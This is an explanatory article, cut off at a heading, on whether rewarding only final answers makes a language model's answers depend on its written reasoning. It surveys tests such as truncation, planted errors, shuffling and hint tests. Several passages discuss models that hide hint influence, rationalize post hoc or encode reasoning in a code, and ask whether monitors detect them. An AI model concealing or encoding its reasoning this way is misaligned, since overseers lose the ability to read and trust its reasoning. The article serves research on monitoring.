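# Does rewarding only final answers make a language model's answers depend more on its written reasoning?

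## What outcome-based training rewards, and what it means for an answer to depend on reasoning

Language models produce text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Many current models write out their working before they answer a hard question. Researchers call this working a chain of thought, or written reasoning. On a mathematics problem, it resembles a student's scratch paper, with intermediate calculations, a check, and perhaps a false start and a correction.

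Language models gain much of their reasoning skill through reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a rule scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. On reasoning problems, the rule usually scores only the final answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, call such a score an outcome-based reward. People still read the written reasoning to find the step that led to a wrong answer, or to notice early that a model is about to misbehave. Both uses assume that the answer depended on that reasoning. Researchers still disagree about whether rewarding only the final answer makes that assumption safer.

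### The stages of training

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token across a large body of text, which produces a base model. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes the base model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the prompt and the tokens so far.

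In most recipes, the next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses. This is the main step in making an instruction-tuned model. Preference tuning then trains the model to produce responses that a judge prefers. One version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a second model to predict human preferences and uses its scores as the reward. Another, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

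In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program sets the reward instead of a judge, either by comparing the model's answer with a known solution or by running the model's code against tests. RLVR can only strengthen what the model already does some of the time. In the first training run described in *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because the model could not yet attempt the task, so no output scored higher than another. A short round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually fixes this.

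Distillation uses SFT to train a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate solutions written by a strong reasoning model, including the reasoning. It involves no reward.

In practice, the order and combination of these stages vary. The open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). *Rufus-Air* (2026) puts RLHF last of eight stages. *Limite 1B* (2026) begins with distillation, then applies DPO, then alternates reinforcement learning with short bursts of SFT. A released "reasoning model" has therefore been trained with several methods, and comparing two such models rarely isolates the effect of the reward. Comparisons between models trained from the same base model are more informative. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes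 one such set of OLMo 3 models with 7 billion parameters. One branch learned from about 2.3 million pieces of reasoning by two other models before any reinforcement learning, while another went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

### What the reward covers

The cleanest large example of outcome-based training is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model without supervised fine-tuning first. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between a pair of tags. The content between the tags was not scored. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, with 16 responses per question. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses also grew much longer, although the model was not rewarded for length. That suggests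 the extra text was helping, but a model can also write at length about an answer it would have given anyway.

The company's main model, DeepSeek-R1, received some rewards that depended on its reasoning, although it is famous for outcome-based training. Its developers alternated supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They rewarded reasoning with a higher share of words in the intended language, because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese. A safety score covered the entire response, including the reasoning, whereas the helpfulness score covered only the final summary.

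The main alternative is process supervision, which scores each step. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) tried both kinds, using a trained model to grade the steps.

### Two routes from question to answer

Write x for the question, c for the written reasoning and s for the final answer. The probability that a model π gives a particular response splits into two factors:

π(c, s | x) = π(c | x) · π(s | x, c)

The first factor is the probability that the model writes that reasoning, given the question. The second is the probability that it gives that answer, given the question and the reasoning. *Of Chains and Gains* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this split to study models that rate photo quality, but the split holds for any model that reasons before it answers.

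The second factor includes x because the question is still in the model's context when it writes the answer. Information can run from the question through the reasoning to the answer (x→c→s, the mediated path), directly from the question to the answer (x→s, the direct path), or along both. For example, a model asked for 17 × 24 might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add those two numbers to get 408. Or it might get 408 from the question alone and write exactly the same text without using the intermediate results.

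Li and colleagues list three ways training could raise accuracy here, all of which increase the reward. The reasoning could improve and the answer could follow it. The direct path from question to answer could improve while the reasoning stays a by-product of the required format. Or both could improve.

The training update splits in the same way. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, write it out for a reward R(s) that is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. J is the average reward, and E means the average over responses sampled from the model:

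∇J = E[ R(s) · ( ∇ log π(c | x) + ∇ log π(s | x, c) ) ]

Each ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the model's weights to make a piece of text more likely. The first term makes reasoning more likely if a correct answer came after it, even if the reasoning did not produce the answer. The second term makes the correct answer more likely given the question x and the reasoning c. This can happen because the model learns to use either c or x better, and the formula does not distinguish between them.

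Zhou and colleagues also show that, where only one answer counts as correct, the average reward for a piece of reasoning equals the probability that the model answers correctly after writing it. The pressure to write reasoning that matters is therefore only as strong as the effect that reasoning already has on the answer. If a model answers correctly 90% of the time after sound reasoning and 30% of the time after muddled reasoning, training will strongly favour the sound kind, but if it is right 90% of the time after either, training will on average favour neither.

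In one of their examples, a model's reasoning ends with "a total of 7 apples" when the correct answer is 6. Some earlier training methods would push the model to answer 6 after that text anyway, which teaches it to disregard its own reasoning. Weighting by reward mostly avoids this, because the model is unlikely to answer 6 after such text. But this works only if the model already follows its reasoning. A model that can get 6 straight from the question will write 6 after the faulty reasoning and receive the full reward, and the update will then strengthen both the faulty reasoning and the habit of ignoring it when answering.

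### A worked example

Most of the training runs in this debate use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. For each question the model writes a group of responses and each gets a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes a response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the model, but this does not affect the argument. Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 24?" four times.

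| Response | Written reasoning | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408 | 408 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Remarks about multiplying carefully, no intermediate results | 408 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 58, 340 + 58 = 398 | 398 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Remarks about multiplying carefully, no intermediate results | 418 | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. The standard deviation is also 0.5 if one divides by the size of the group, as *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) does, so the advantages come out at +1 and −1. (Dividing by one less than the group size gives about ±0.87 and changes nothing else.)

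Response 1 worked the answer out in the text, while the answer in response 2 does not depend on the text, yet every token in both responses gets the same advantage. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that an outcome-only reward always gives the decisive step and the filler around it identical credit. Response 3, which was sound apart from one slip, gets the same penalty as a bad guess. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) points out that a form of solution that appears more often among the correct responses receives more credit in total. If three correct responses in a larger group were guesses and one was a derivation, the guesses would together receive three times as much credit as the derivation. If all four responses in the original group had been right, every advantage would have been zero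 and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

This example shows only one group, which makes GRPO's assignment of credit look less selective than it is. The remarks in response 2 also appear in response 4, where they get −1, which cancels the credit they get in response 2. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) proves more generally that, averaged over large groups, each token gets credit in proportion to how much it raises the chance of a correct answer. Suppose that chance is 0.5 after the model reads the question. In response 1, it might rise to 0.7 after "340", to 0.9 after "68" and to 1 after the sum, so each of those steps gets part of the credit. In response 2, it stays at 0.5 until the model writes the answer, which gets all the credit.

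So, given enough attempts, outcome-based training can reinforce useful reasoning steps without anyone grading them, but only when those steps change the chance of a correct answer. If the model would have produced 408 after any text at all, its chance of success stays the same throughout the reasoning, and derivation and filler both receive zero credit on average.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

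Dependence is how much the answer changes when someone changes the written reasoning but leaves the question alone. Experimenters measure it by cutting the reasoning short or planting errors in it. If a model calculates its answer from the written steps, changing a figure in them should change the answer, whereas a model that already knows the answer will give the same one regardless. Dependence here refers only to how the trained model produces its answers. Li and colleagues note that reasoning a trained model no longer uses may still have played a part in its training.

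Reasoning is useful if it helps someone reach the right answer. It can raise another model's accuracy even if the model that wrote it would have given the same answer without it. Similarly, a homeowner may write directions that a guest needs, even though the homeowner could drive home without them.

Reasoning is checkable if a reader could follow it to the answer. An auditor can check an itemised expense claim by adding up the lines, even if the employee chose the total first and then found receipts to match. Yu and colleagues describe this kind of case, in which the reasoning is checkable but did not produce the answer, and the reverse, in which the answer depends on the reasoning but the text is too vague for anyone else to follow.

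Acknowledgement is whether the reasoning states what influenced the model's answer. Suppose a manager hires a friend's son and writes a memo listing his qualifications, all of them true and easy to confirm, but leaves out the friendship. Researchers create a similar situation by putting a hint in the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses two separate checks. One looks only at the answer, to see whether it went the way the influence pointed, and the other looks only at the reasoning, to see whether it cites the influence as a reason.

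Researchers often use "faithfulness" to mean several of these, so a result about one gets treated as evidence about another. For example, a model that stops mentioning hints may still use the arithmetic it writes out to reach its answer.

### The question and the two answers

Researchers disagree about whether rewarding only the final answer makes the answer depend more on the written reasoning. One side argues that it does. On problems too hard to answer in a single step, the responses that succeed are mostly those that work through the computation in the text, so rewarding success rewards using the text. Pang and Wang's credit result supports this, and *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) takes the same position in its title, with the proviso "but Only With the Right Data". The other side argues that the reasoning remains optional, because any route to a correct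 answer earns the full reward, including answering directly without using the reasoning. In support of this view, Yu and colleagues find that RLVR raises accuracy without reliably raising dependence. Both sides can accept all of the algebra above, but they disagree about how often answering directly is good enough to earn the reward on the problems people train on.

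## How researchers test whether an answer depends on the reasoning

A model can write the same reasoning whether or not it uses that reasoning to reach its answer, so researchers test for dependence by changing the text rather than by reading it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced several of the tests still in use in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used a 175-billion-parameter model, trained by RLHF as an assistant, and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they sampled 100 pieces of reasoning, averaging four sentences each.

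### Early answering, added mistakes and filler text

Early answering is the original truncation test. Lanham and colleagues gave the model none of its reasoning, then the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, and asked for an answer each time. If the model gives its eventual answer after one sentence out of four, the other three did not change it, and the reasoning looks post-hoc. For each question set, they plotted how often the early answers matched the eventual ones against how much of the reasoning the model had seen, and used the area over that curve as the score. The score is 0 if every early answer matches, and it is higher when the eventual answer appears later.

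In the added-mistakes test, a second model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error. The researchers deleted everything after that sentence, let the original model continue reasoning, and asked for its answer. In one example, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of everyone owns at least four. The error changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67%. The researchers count an answer that changes like this as dependent on the reasoning.

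| Question set | Early answering | Added mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The two tests rank the question sets in almost the same order, which is some evidence that they measure the same thing. LogiQA has the second-highest scores even though reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, so reasoning can change many answers without improving accuracy much. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time without reasoning, so it rarely needed reasoning to answer correctly.

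Researchers use filler text to test whether reasoning helps only because each extra token gives the model more computation before it answers. Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest sample. Accuracy did not rise above the level without reasoning, and on two question sets it dropped slightly, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such strings in training. When they reworded the reasoning instead, accuracy stayed about the same, so the gain did not come from information hidden in the exact wording.

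To compare models of different sizes, they measured how often a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, which takes less computation. On seven of the eight question sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on open models and found two problems with it.

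Weak models favour particular letters on multiple-choice questions, so they often give the same answer twice whatever they write in between. Bentham and colleagues therefore divided the match rate by the rate at which the model keeps its letter when the options are shuffled. If a weak model matches 60% of the time and keeps its letter 90% of the time, while a strong one matches 90% of the time and keeps its letter 30% of the time, their corrected scores are 0.67 and 3, which are much further apart than the original rates. After this correction, the smaller models' answers no longer appeared to be independent of their reasoning.

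The other problem is that the corrected score was closely correlated with accuracy (R² = 0.74). A model that is usually right both with and without written reasoning will usually give the same answer both ways. Training that makes a model more accurate when it answers without reasoning will therefore also raise the match rate, which affects any comparison before and after training. The higher match rate may reflect a real loss of dependence, because the model now needs the text less, but it does not show that the model has learned to disregard text it does need.

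### CIR, a truncation score based on probabilities

Counting changed answers is crude. If cutting the reasoning takes the probability of an answer from 95% to 55%, the most likely answer is still the same and the test records no effect. Yu and colleagues use the probabilities themselves in their Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR):

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS( Bernoulli(p_k) || Bernoulli(p_T) ), summed over k = 1 to T

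Here T is the number of tokens in the reasoning, p_k is the probability that the model gives its final answer if it must answer after the first k tokens, and p_T is the probability after all of them. Bernoulli(p) is the distribution of a coin that lands heads with probability p, where heads stands for giving that final answer. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. For two coins with probabilities p and q it is

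JS = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2, where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and JS runs from 0 for identical coins to ln 2, about 0.69, for coins that always land on opposite sides. Take two pieces of reasoning, each four tokens long and each ending with the answer at 0.95:

| Tokens read | Case A: p_k | Case A: JS | Case B: p_k | Case B: JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
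| 1 | 0.90 | 0.0046 | 0.25 | 0.2926 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.0019 | 0.25 | 0.2926 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.2569 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| CIR (average) | | about 0.002 | | about 0.21 |

In case A, the model's answer was nearly certain after one token, so the rest of the text hardly affected it. In case B, the answer was no better than chance until the last token. Chance is 0.25 for a question with four options.

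Because CIR is an average over tokens, it also depends on what the model writes after it has found the answer. Suppose the probability stays at 0.25 for ten tokens and then jumps to 0.95. If the reasoning stops at token 11, CIR is about 0.27. If the model goes on to check its work until token 100, CIR is about 0.03, although it found the answer in the same way. Models that learn to double-check at length can therefore score lower only because of the extra checking. A CIR near zero can also come from a model that is unsure throughout. If the probability stays at 0.30, the reasoning made no difference, but the model also never settled on an answer.

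High scores can mislead too, because cutting the reasoning short can break something else. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) describes a system that answers in a fixed sequence of labelled steps. Cutting it off after the second step lowered accuracy from 78.1% to 32.6%, below the 44.7% average for answering from memory alone. Losing some reasoning should not make a model less accurate than having none, so it is more likely that the cut left the required format unfinished and the model could not reach the part where the answer goes.

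### Planting an error and making the model continue

Truncation shows whether a model needs its written reasoning, but not whether it follows reasoning it doesn't need. Researchers test for that by inserting errors into the reasoning. For example, a model that can correctly answer 17 × 24 without written reasoning might still answer 398 instead of 408 when "340 + 68" is changed to "340 + 58".

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, give the most detailed recent version. They start from questions that the model answered correctly in at least three steps. They alter one step, delete everything after it, and make the model continue from there. On arithmetic problems they change a number or swap an operator. On other questions they use five kinds of verbal error:

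- asserting a wrong answer with confidence
- ruling out the right answer
- flipping a conclusion
- adding a misleading analogy
- denying a factual premise

Researchers insert an error a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the model's written reasoning. If the error leads the model to a wrong answer (error propagation), the answer depended on the reasoning. If the model still gets the right answer, it either continued without correcting the error (silent bypass) or corrected it (self-correction).

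Measurements of the rate of error propagation are fairly reliable. Two people independently labelled 500 continuations and agreed in every case on whether the error had propagated. Telling silent bypass from self-correction is much harder. Jia and Mu used another language model to sort the continuations, and when they reworded its instructions, the share of non-propagating cases classified as bypass ranged from 4% to 89%. Any claim that one kind of model "self-corrects more" therefore needs to be checked against the wording of the sorting instructions.

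The position of the error also matters, because the model may simply copy an error in the last line. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models often copy a planted wrong final value. Such a model scores as highly dependent on its reasoning, although it used only the last number. A planted sentence can also be so unlike the model's own writing that it disrupts the text that follows. For this reason, *LIFT* (2025) uses truncation as a separate check, measuring how much the answer's log-probability drops when a step and everything after it are removed.

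Researchers also have to choose between letting the model keep writing and forcing it to answer immediately. Jia and Mu object to asking for the answer in a new conversational turn, because the model can then work the question out again. But a model that keeps writing can do that too. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, by removing the reasoning entirely. When the models could write freely, OLMo-3.1-32B still solved 28% of the problems and DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 46%. When they had to complete the phrase "Thus, the answer is", both scored zero.

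Forcing an immediate answer tests what the model can get from the altered text without writing more, while letting it continue freely tests whether the alteration still affects the answer after further reasoning. If the model recovers from an error while continuing, it may have done so by reasoning in writing, so the recovery is little evidence that written reasoning doesn't affect the answer.

### Swapping in other reasoning

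Researchers can make a more drastic change by replacing all of the model's reasoning with reasoning from a different question. If the answer then becomes much less probable, the model was using the content of its own reasoning, but if the probability stays the same, any text of that length would have worked as well.

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) used a swap to test whether their small models' answers depended on their written reasoning. The models were trained on grade-school mathematics problems. The average drop in the answer's probability ranged from 0.05 to 0.92 across runs. Even the smallest drop was statistically significant, so significance here shows only that the answers depended on the reasoning at least slightly.

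Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, tried to test how much an answer depends on the written reasoning and how much it depends directly on the question. For the first, they replaced the reasoning with randomized chains. For the second, they kept the reasoning and added a misleading remark to the question, such as "I think the answer is w", where w is wrong. On addition, random reasoning lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 99.8% to 99.4%, while the misleading remark lowered it to 82.6%. On multiplication, random reasoning lowered accuracy from 81.6% to 4.0%, and the remark did no harm. GPT-4 therefore needed its written steps to multiply but not to add, a difference that a single score for the model would have hidden.

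The test of the direct path from question to answer is weaker than the test of the path through the written reasoning. The direct-path test uses a remark giving a stranger's opinion, so it measures how suggestible the model is. A model can work out an answer directly from the question and still ignore the remark, so a null result does not rule out the direct path. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, neither the remark nor the change to the reasoning had a significant effect on GPT-4, but its answers must have come from the question, the only remaining source.

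### Shuffling words and reordering steps

Shuffling the reasoning helps show what the model uses from the text, because it destroys the order but keeps the content, which swapping removes.

Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, had one model write the reasoning, then gave a fixed copy, intact or scrambled, to the model that answers. In one of their set-ups, on a hard multiple-choice test, accuracy was 49.9% with no reasoning and 84.2% with the full reasoning. It was 83.5% when the sentences were shuffled, 78.3% when blocks of three words were shuffled, and 69.6% when all the words were shuffled. Encyclopedia passages of similar length on the same topic gave almost no gain, so the words had to come from reasoning about the question. Deleting sentences that announced the answer made little difference, so the model was not just copying a conclusion.

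Chen and colleagues found even greater tolerance on the AIME problems when they forced an immediate answer:

| Reasoning supplied | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.0% | 91.3% | 88.7% |
| Lines shuffled | 78.0% | 90.9% | 89.7% |
| Words shuffled | 77.7% | 62.2% | 89.7% |
| Tokens shuffled | 1.3% | 3.3% | 16.3% |
| None | 0% | 4.0% | 0% |

Despite the result in the second row, these models still need the reasoning, since they score close to zero without it. They depend almost completely on the text but hardly at all on the order of its lines. One reason is that AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, and a long solution usually states the answer somewhere. Masking all the digits took accuracy to zero, whereas masking all the letters raised it by 4.7 points. The models were not just picking the most frequent number, because adding a false answer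 three times as often as the true one changed nothing. Order mattered more when the answer was a computer program. Shuffling the lines then lowered OLMo's score from 55.9% to 46.3%, and shuffling the words lowered it almost to zero.

These results bear on an objection to truncation and error insertion raised in *CRoS* by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that devised CIR. Both tests change the information available to the model as well as the course of its reasoning. Cutting the working for 17 × 24 after "17 × 20 = 340" removes the figure 68, the final addition and perhaps the answer, 408. The model's answer may then change because it was going to add 340 and 68, or because it was going to copy the last number on the page. A planted error is ambiguous in the same way, because it supplies a false figure that the model could copy without following the reasoning.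 A high score may therefore reflect sensitivity to content rather than reliance on the reasoning process.

Their alternative is to keep every step intact and change only the order. They treat each line as a step, draw M random orderings that differ enough from the original, and compute

F = ℓ(s) − (1/M) Σ ℓ(s̃_j), summed over j = 1 to M

where s is the original reasoning, s̃_j is the j-th reordering, and ℓ is the log-probability of the original answer given the question and that text, averaged over the answer's tokens. If ℓ is −0.05 for the original and averages −0.45 for the reorderings, F is 0.40, which they read as strong reliance on the reasoning. If the order makes no difference, F is zero.

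The truncation and error scores remain valid despite the objection if dependence means only that the answer changes when the reasoning changes, because sensitivity to content is then a form of dependence. But it is a good objection to concluding from those scores that the model worked through the steps.

The shuffling experiments show that a model may need every line of its solution without needing them in a particular order. In that case, F is near zero even though the answer depends heavily on the text. Reordering can also change some of the information, because "subtract 5 from that" means something else when a different line comes before it. Yu, Chen and colleagues designed the score as a training reward, so they compute it with a frozen copy of the model from before training. The score therefore measures how that earlier model responds to the new text, which is only indirect evidence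 about the trained model.

### SR, or what a second reader can recover

The tests so far concern the model that wrote the reasoning. Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), the companion to CIR, concerns somebody else reading it. Yu and colleagues first delete the final answer wherever it appears word for word in the reasoning t, which leaves t′. They then give t′ to a second model, the verifier, once with the question q and once without it:

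SR = 1 if the verifier gives the same answer from (q, t′) as from t′ alone, and 0 otherwise

Averaged over many responses, SR is the share of cases in which the question added nothing to the reasoning. It therefore measures how checkable the written reasoning is and doesn't show whether the model used it.

Yu and colleagues call the measure permissive, as the problem 17 × 24 illustrates. Reasoning that only advises multiplying carefully scores 0, and reasoning that reads "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, now add them" scores 1. Both scores are correct. But "I need to multiply 17 by 24 and will take care over it" also scores 1, because a capable verifier can do the multiplication from the restated question. It can also fill in steps that the reasoning skipped. A low SR is therefore good evidence that the reasoning is too vague to check, but a high SR does not show that it includes every step. Restated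 questions are the largest gap, so Yu and colleagues also use a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question before the verifier reads the reasoning.

As defined, SR also compares the verifier's two answers with each other, not with the model's answer. Reasoning that leads the verifier to 398 both times therefore scores 1 even if the model answered 408. Sullivan and Koller avoid this problem in a similar test of readability. They show other models the first tenth of the reasoning, then the first two tenths, and so on, always without the question, and count how often these models reach the original model's answer.

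### The hint test

In the hint test, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark from the user. They keep the cases in which the model's answer changed to the hinted one, and a judge, usually another language model, checks whether the reasoning mentions using the hint. Hint acknowledgement is the share of these cases in which it does. If a hint changes 200 answers out of 1,000 and the reasoning mentions using it in 50 of those 200, hint acknowledgement is 25%. Yu, Chen and colleagues run such a test with four kinds of hint on 27 sets of puzzles.

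The percentage leaves out the other 800 questions, so a model that follows every hint and one that almost never does can both score 25%. Training can also change which cases are counted. If a model learns to stop following obvious hints, the later score covers only the hints it still follows, and those may be easier or harder to mention.

A high score for disclosing hints does not show that the answer depends on the written reasoning. A model might write "the user suggests B, so I'll go with B" and then answer B. If researchers delete that sentence, the model may well answer B again because the hint is still in the question. In that case, the answer did not depend on the sentence, even though the sentence fully disclosed the hint's influence.

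A hint can also bias the reasoning from the start, so that the model weighs the evidence in favour of the hinted answer, never mentions the hint, and reaches that answer because of what it wrote. *Thought Branches* (2025) tests for this by moving reasoning from a prompt with the hint to one without it. The experiment uses 40 problems on which a hint raised the chance of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each problem, the researchers take one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They place its first sentence after the same question without the hint, let the model finish 100 times, then do the same with the first two sentences, and so on. Since the hint is gone, any remaining bias towards the hinted answer must come from the copied sentences.

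*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) takes the cases that a hint test marks as unfaithful and replaces all of the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changes, it depended on the reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint. The paper uses such evidence to argue that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. If the answer stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the hint is still in the prompt and can produce the answer on its own. *Lie to Me* (2026) also treats faithfulness about planted hints as narrower than faithfulness of reasoning in general.

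### Whether the tests catch a model that rationalizes

All of these tests are hard to verify because, as Lanham and colleagues acknowledged, nobody has an independent record of how the model reached its answer. One way around this is to build a model whose reasoning is post-hoc by design and check whether the tests detect it.

In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B-Think on three kinds of puzzle that a similar model solved less than 20% of the time without reasoning and more than 90% of the time with it. They used 5,000 examples of each kind, with the correct answer in the prompt and a full derivation for the model to imitate. Because the prompt already supplies the answer, the derivation cannot be its source. Other versions of the model learned to write reasoning about an unrelated puzzle before answering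 correctly, or to write their reasoning in a code.

Their main test for post-hoc reasoning compares the probability of the answer with the reasoning (p_orig) and without it (p_nec):

Necessity = (log p_orig − log p_nec) / −(log p_orig + log p_nec)

A value near 1 means the model needs the reasoning, and a value near 0 means it does not. The test detected the rationalizing models, whose score kept falling during training, while the score of normally trained models changed less. Replacing the reasoning with text about another puzzle identified the models trained to write irrelevant reasoning. Paraphrasing the reasoning identified the models that used a code, although this signal faded later in training on one of the puzzles.

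This evidence is weaker than it looks. When Liu and colleagues removed the reasoning from the rationalizing models, they left the correct answer in the prompt. A model with the answer in its prompt will naturally give it without reasoning, so this was about the easiest case to detect. The test of irrelevant reasoning has a similar flaw, because it replaces one irrelevant text with another.

The formula can also exaggerate the reasoning's effect. If the answer has a probability of 0.999 with reasoning and 0.99 without, necessity is 0.82, although the reasoning raised the probability by less than one percentage point. Comparing each model with an earlier version of itself, as Liu and colleagues do, reduces this problem but does not remove it.

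They also did not try CIR, planted errors or reordered steps on these models, which are an easy case. Those tests also have not been tried on the harder case of a model that has learned to solve a problem internally, with no answer in the prompt, and to write a convincing derivation afterwards.

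## The view that outcome rewards make answers depend more on reasoning

The strongest reason to expect outcome-based rewards to make a model's answers depend more on its written reasoning is that some problems are too long for the model to solve without writing anything down. If it answers them immediately, it can only guess, so only responses whose answers depend on the written reasoning earn the reward reliably. This argument assumes that such problems exist for real models and that training leads models to solve them in writing.

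### Why long calculations have to pass through the text

Almost all current language models are transformers, which produce each token by passing the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use results from earlier layers but not from later ones. To build further on a result from a late layer, the model has to write it down as a token and run the stack again. If a calculation needs more consecutive steps than one pass allows, the model must therefore write some of the intermediate results in the text.

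Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate a model's opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest calculation it can do between two points that people can read, such as two tokens. They break the model's arithmetic into operations with at most two inputs and count the longest run of operations that must happen one after another. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the model can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. Finding the true minimum for a whole model is intractable, so they calculate upper bounds. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, the bound is 4,490 steps with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 with 27 billion.

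These limits are high enough that multiplying 17 by 24 falls far below them. A calculation longer than the limit has to go through the text, but a shorter one need not. The argument also depends on the architecture. A transformer's limit grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, whereas the limit for a recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from each token to the next, grows in proportion to the length. A model that reasoned in hidden vectors instead of tokens could do far more calculation without writing it down.

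Reinforcement learning does not change the limit. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a related measure, defined to depend on a model's design and overall training recipe but not to change with ordinary prompting, distillation or reinforcement learning. They find that it has grown slowly across open-weight models in recent years. Training can still teach a model to use its existing depth better, and so to do in one pass the reasoning it used to write out.

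Even where the written reasoning is necessary, a reader may not be able to follow it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat tokens as readable mainly because models learned to write by imitating people. They note that reasoning training instead rewards text for helping to solve problems, and that much more of this training could make the text harder to interpret. The argument from necessity concerns whether answers depend on the reasoning, so it doesn't guarantee that people can check that reasoning.

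### A puzzle that a model cannot solve in one step

Training may also fail to find the written solution. If every correct response is a lucky guess, they have nothing useful in common for training to reinforce. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) work out when training succeeds for a very small transformer on one kind of puzzle.

The puzzle gives the model a jumbled list of one-way links between numbered points. The links form two separate chains of equal length. The model also gets a starting point and has to name the last point on that chain. For example:

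7→2, 8→5, 2→6, 1→4, 3→7, 5→1; start at 3

The chain is 3→7→2→6, so the answer is 6. The other chain ends at 4. The model can write any number of points, and its response ends as soon as it writes 6 or 4. The reward is 1 for ending on 6 and 0 for ending on 4, so writing "7, 2, 6" gets the same reward as writing "6" immediately.

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that a transformer with any fixed number of layers cannot always give the right answer immediately once the chains are long enough. The proof uses two complexity classes, TC⁰ and NC¹. TC⁰ contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve using gates that take any number of inputs and check whether enough of them are on. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve using gates with only a few inputs, if the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Both classes also require the circuits to stay reasonably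 small. Earlier researchers had shown that a fixed-depth transformer that answers immediately and stores its numbers with limited precision can solve only problems in TC⁰.

One of the hardest problems in NC¹ is working out the combined effect of a long series of shuffles of five objects. The proof turns tracking one object through the shuffles into following a chain of links. A model that could always find the end of the chain in one step could therefore solve the shuffling problem too, which would make TC⁰ and NC¹ the same class. The result assumes that the two classes are different, as is widely believed.

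The theorem shows that, for any number of layers, there is some chain length at which a model's accuracy in one step stays below 100% by a fixed amount. A deep model could still solve short chains in one step, and the theorem does not show that its accuracy on long chains falls to chance.

### When training finds the written solution

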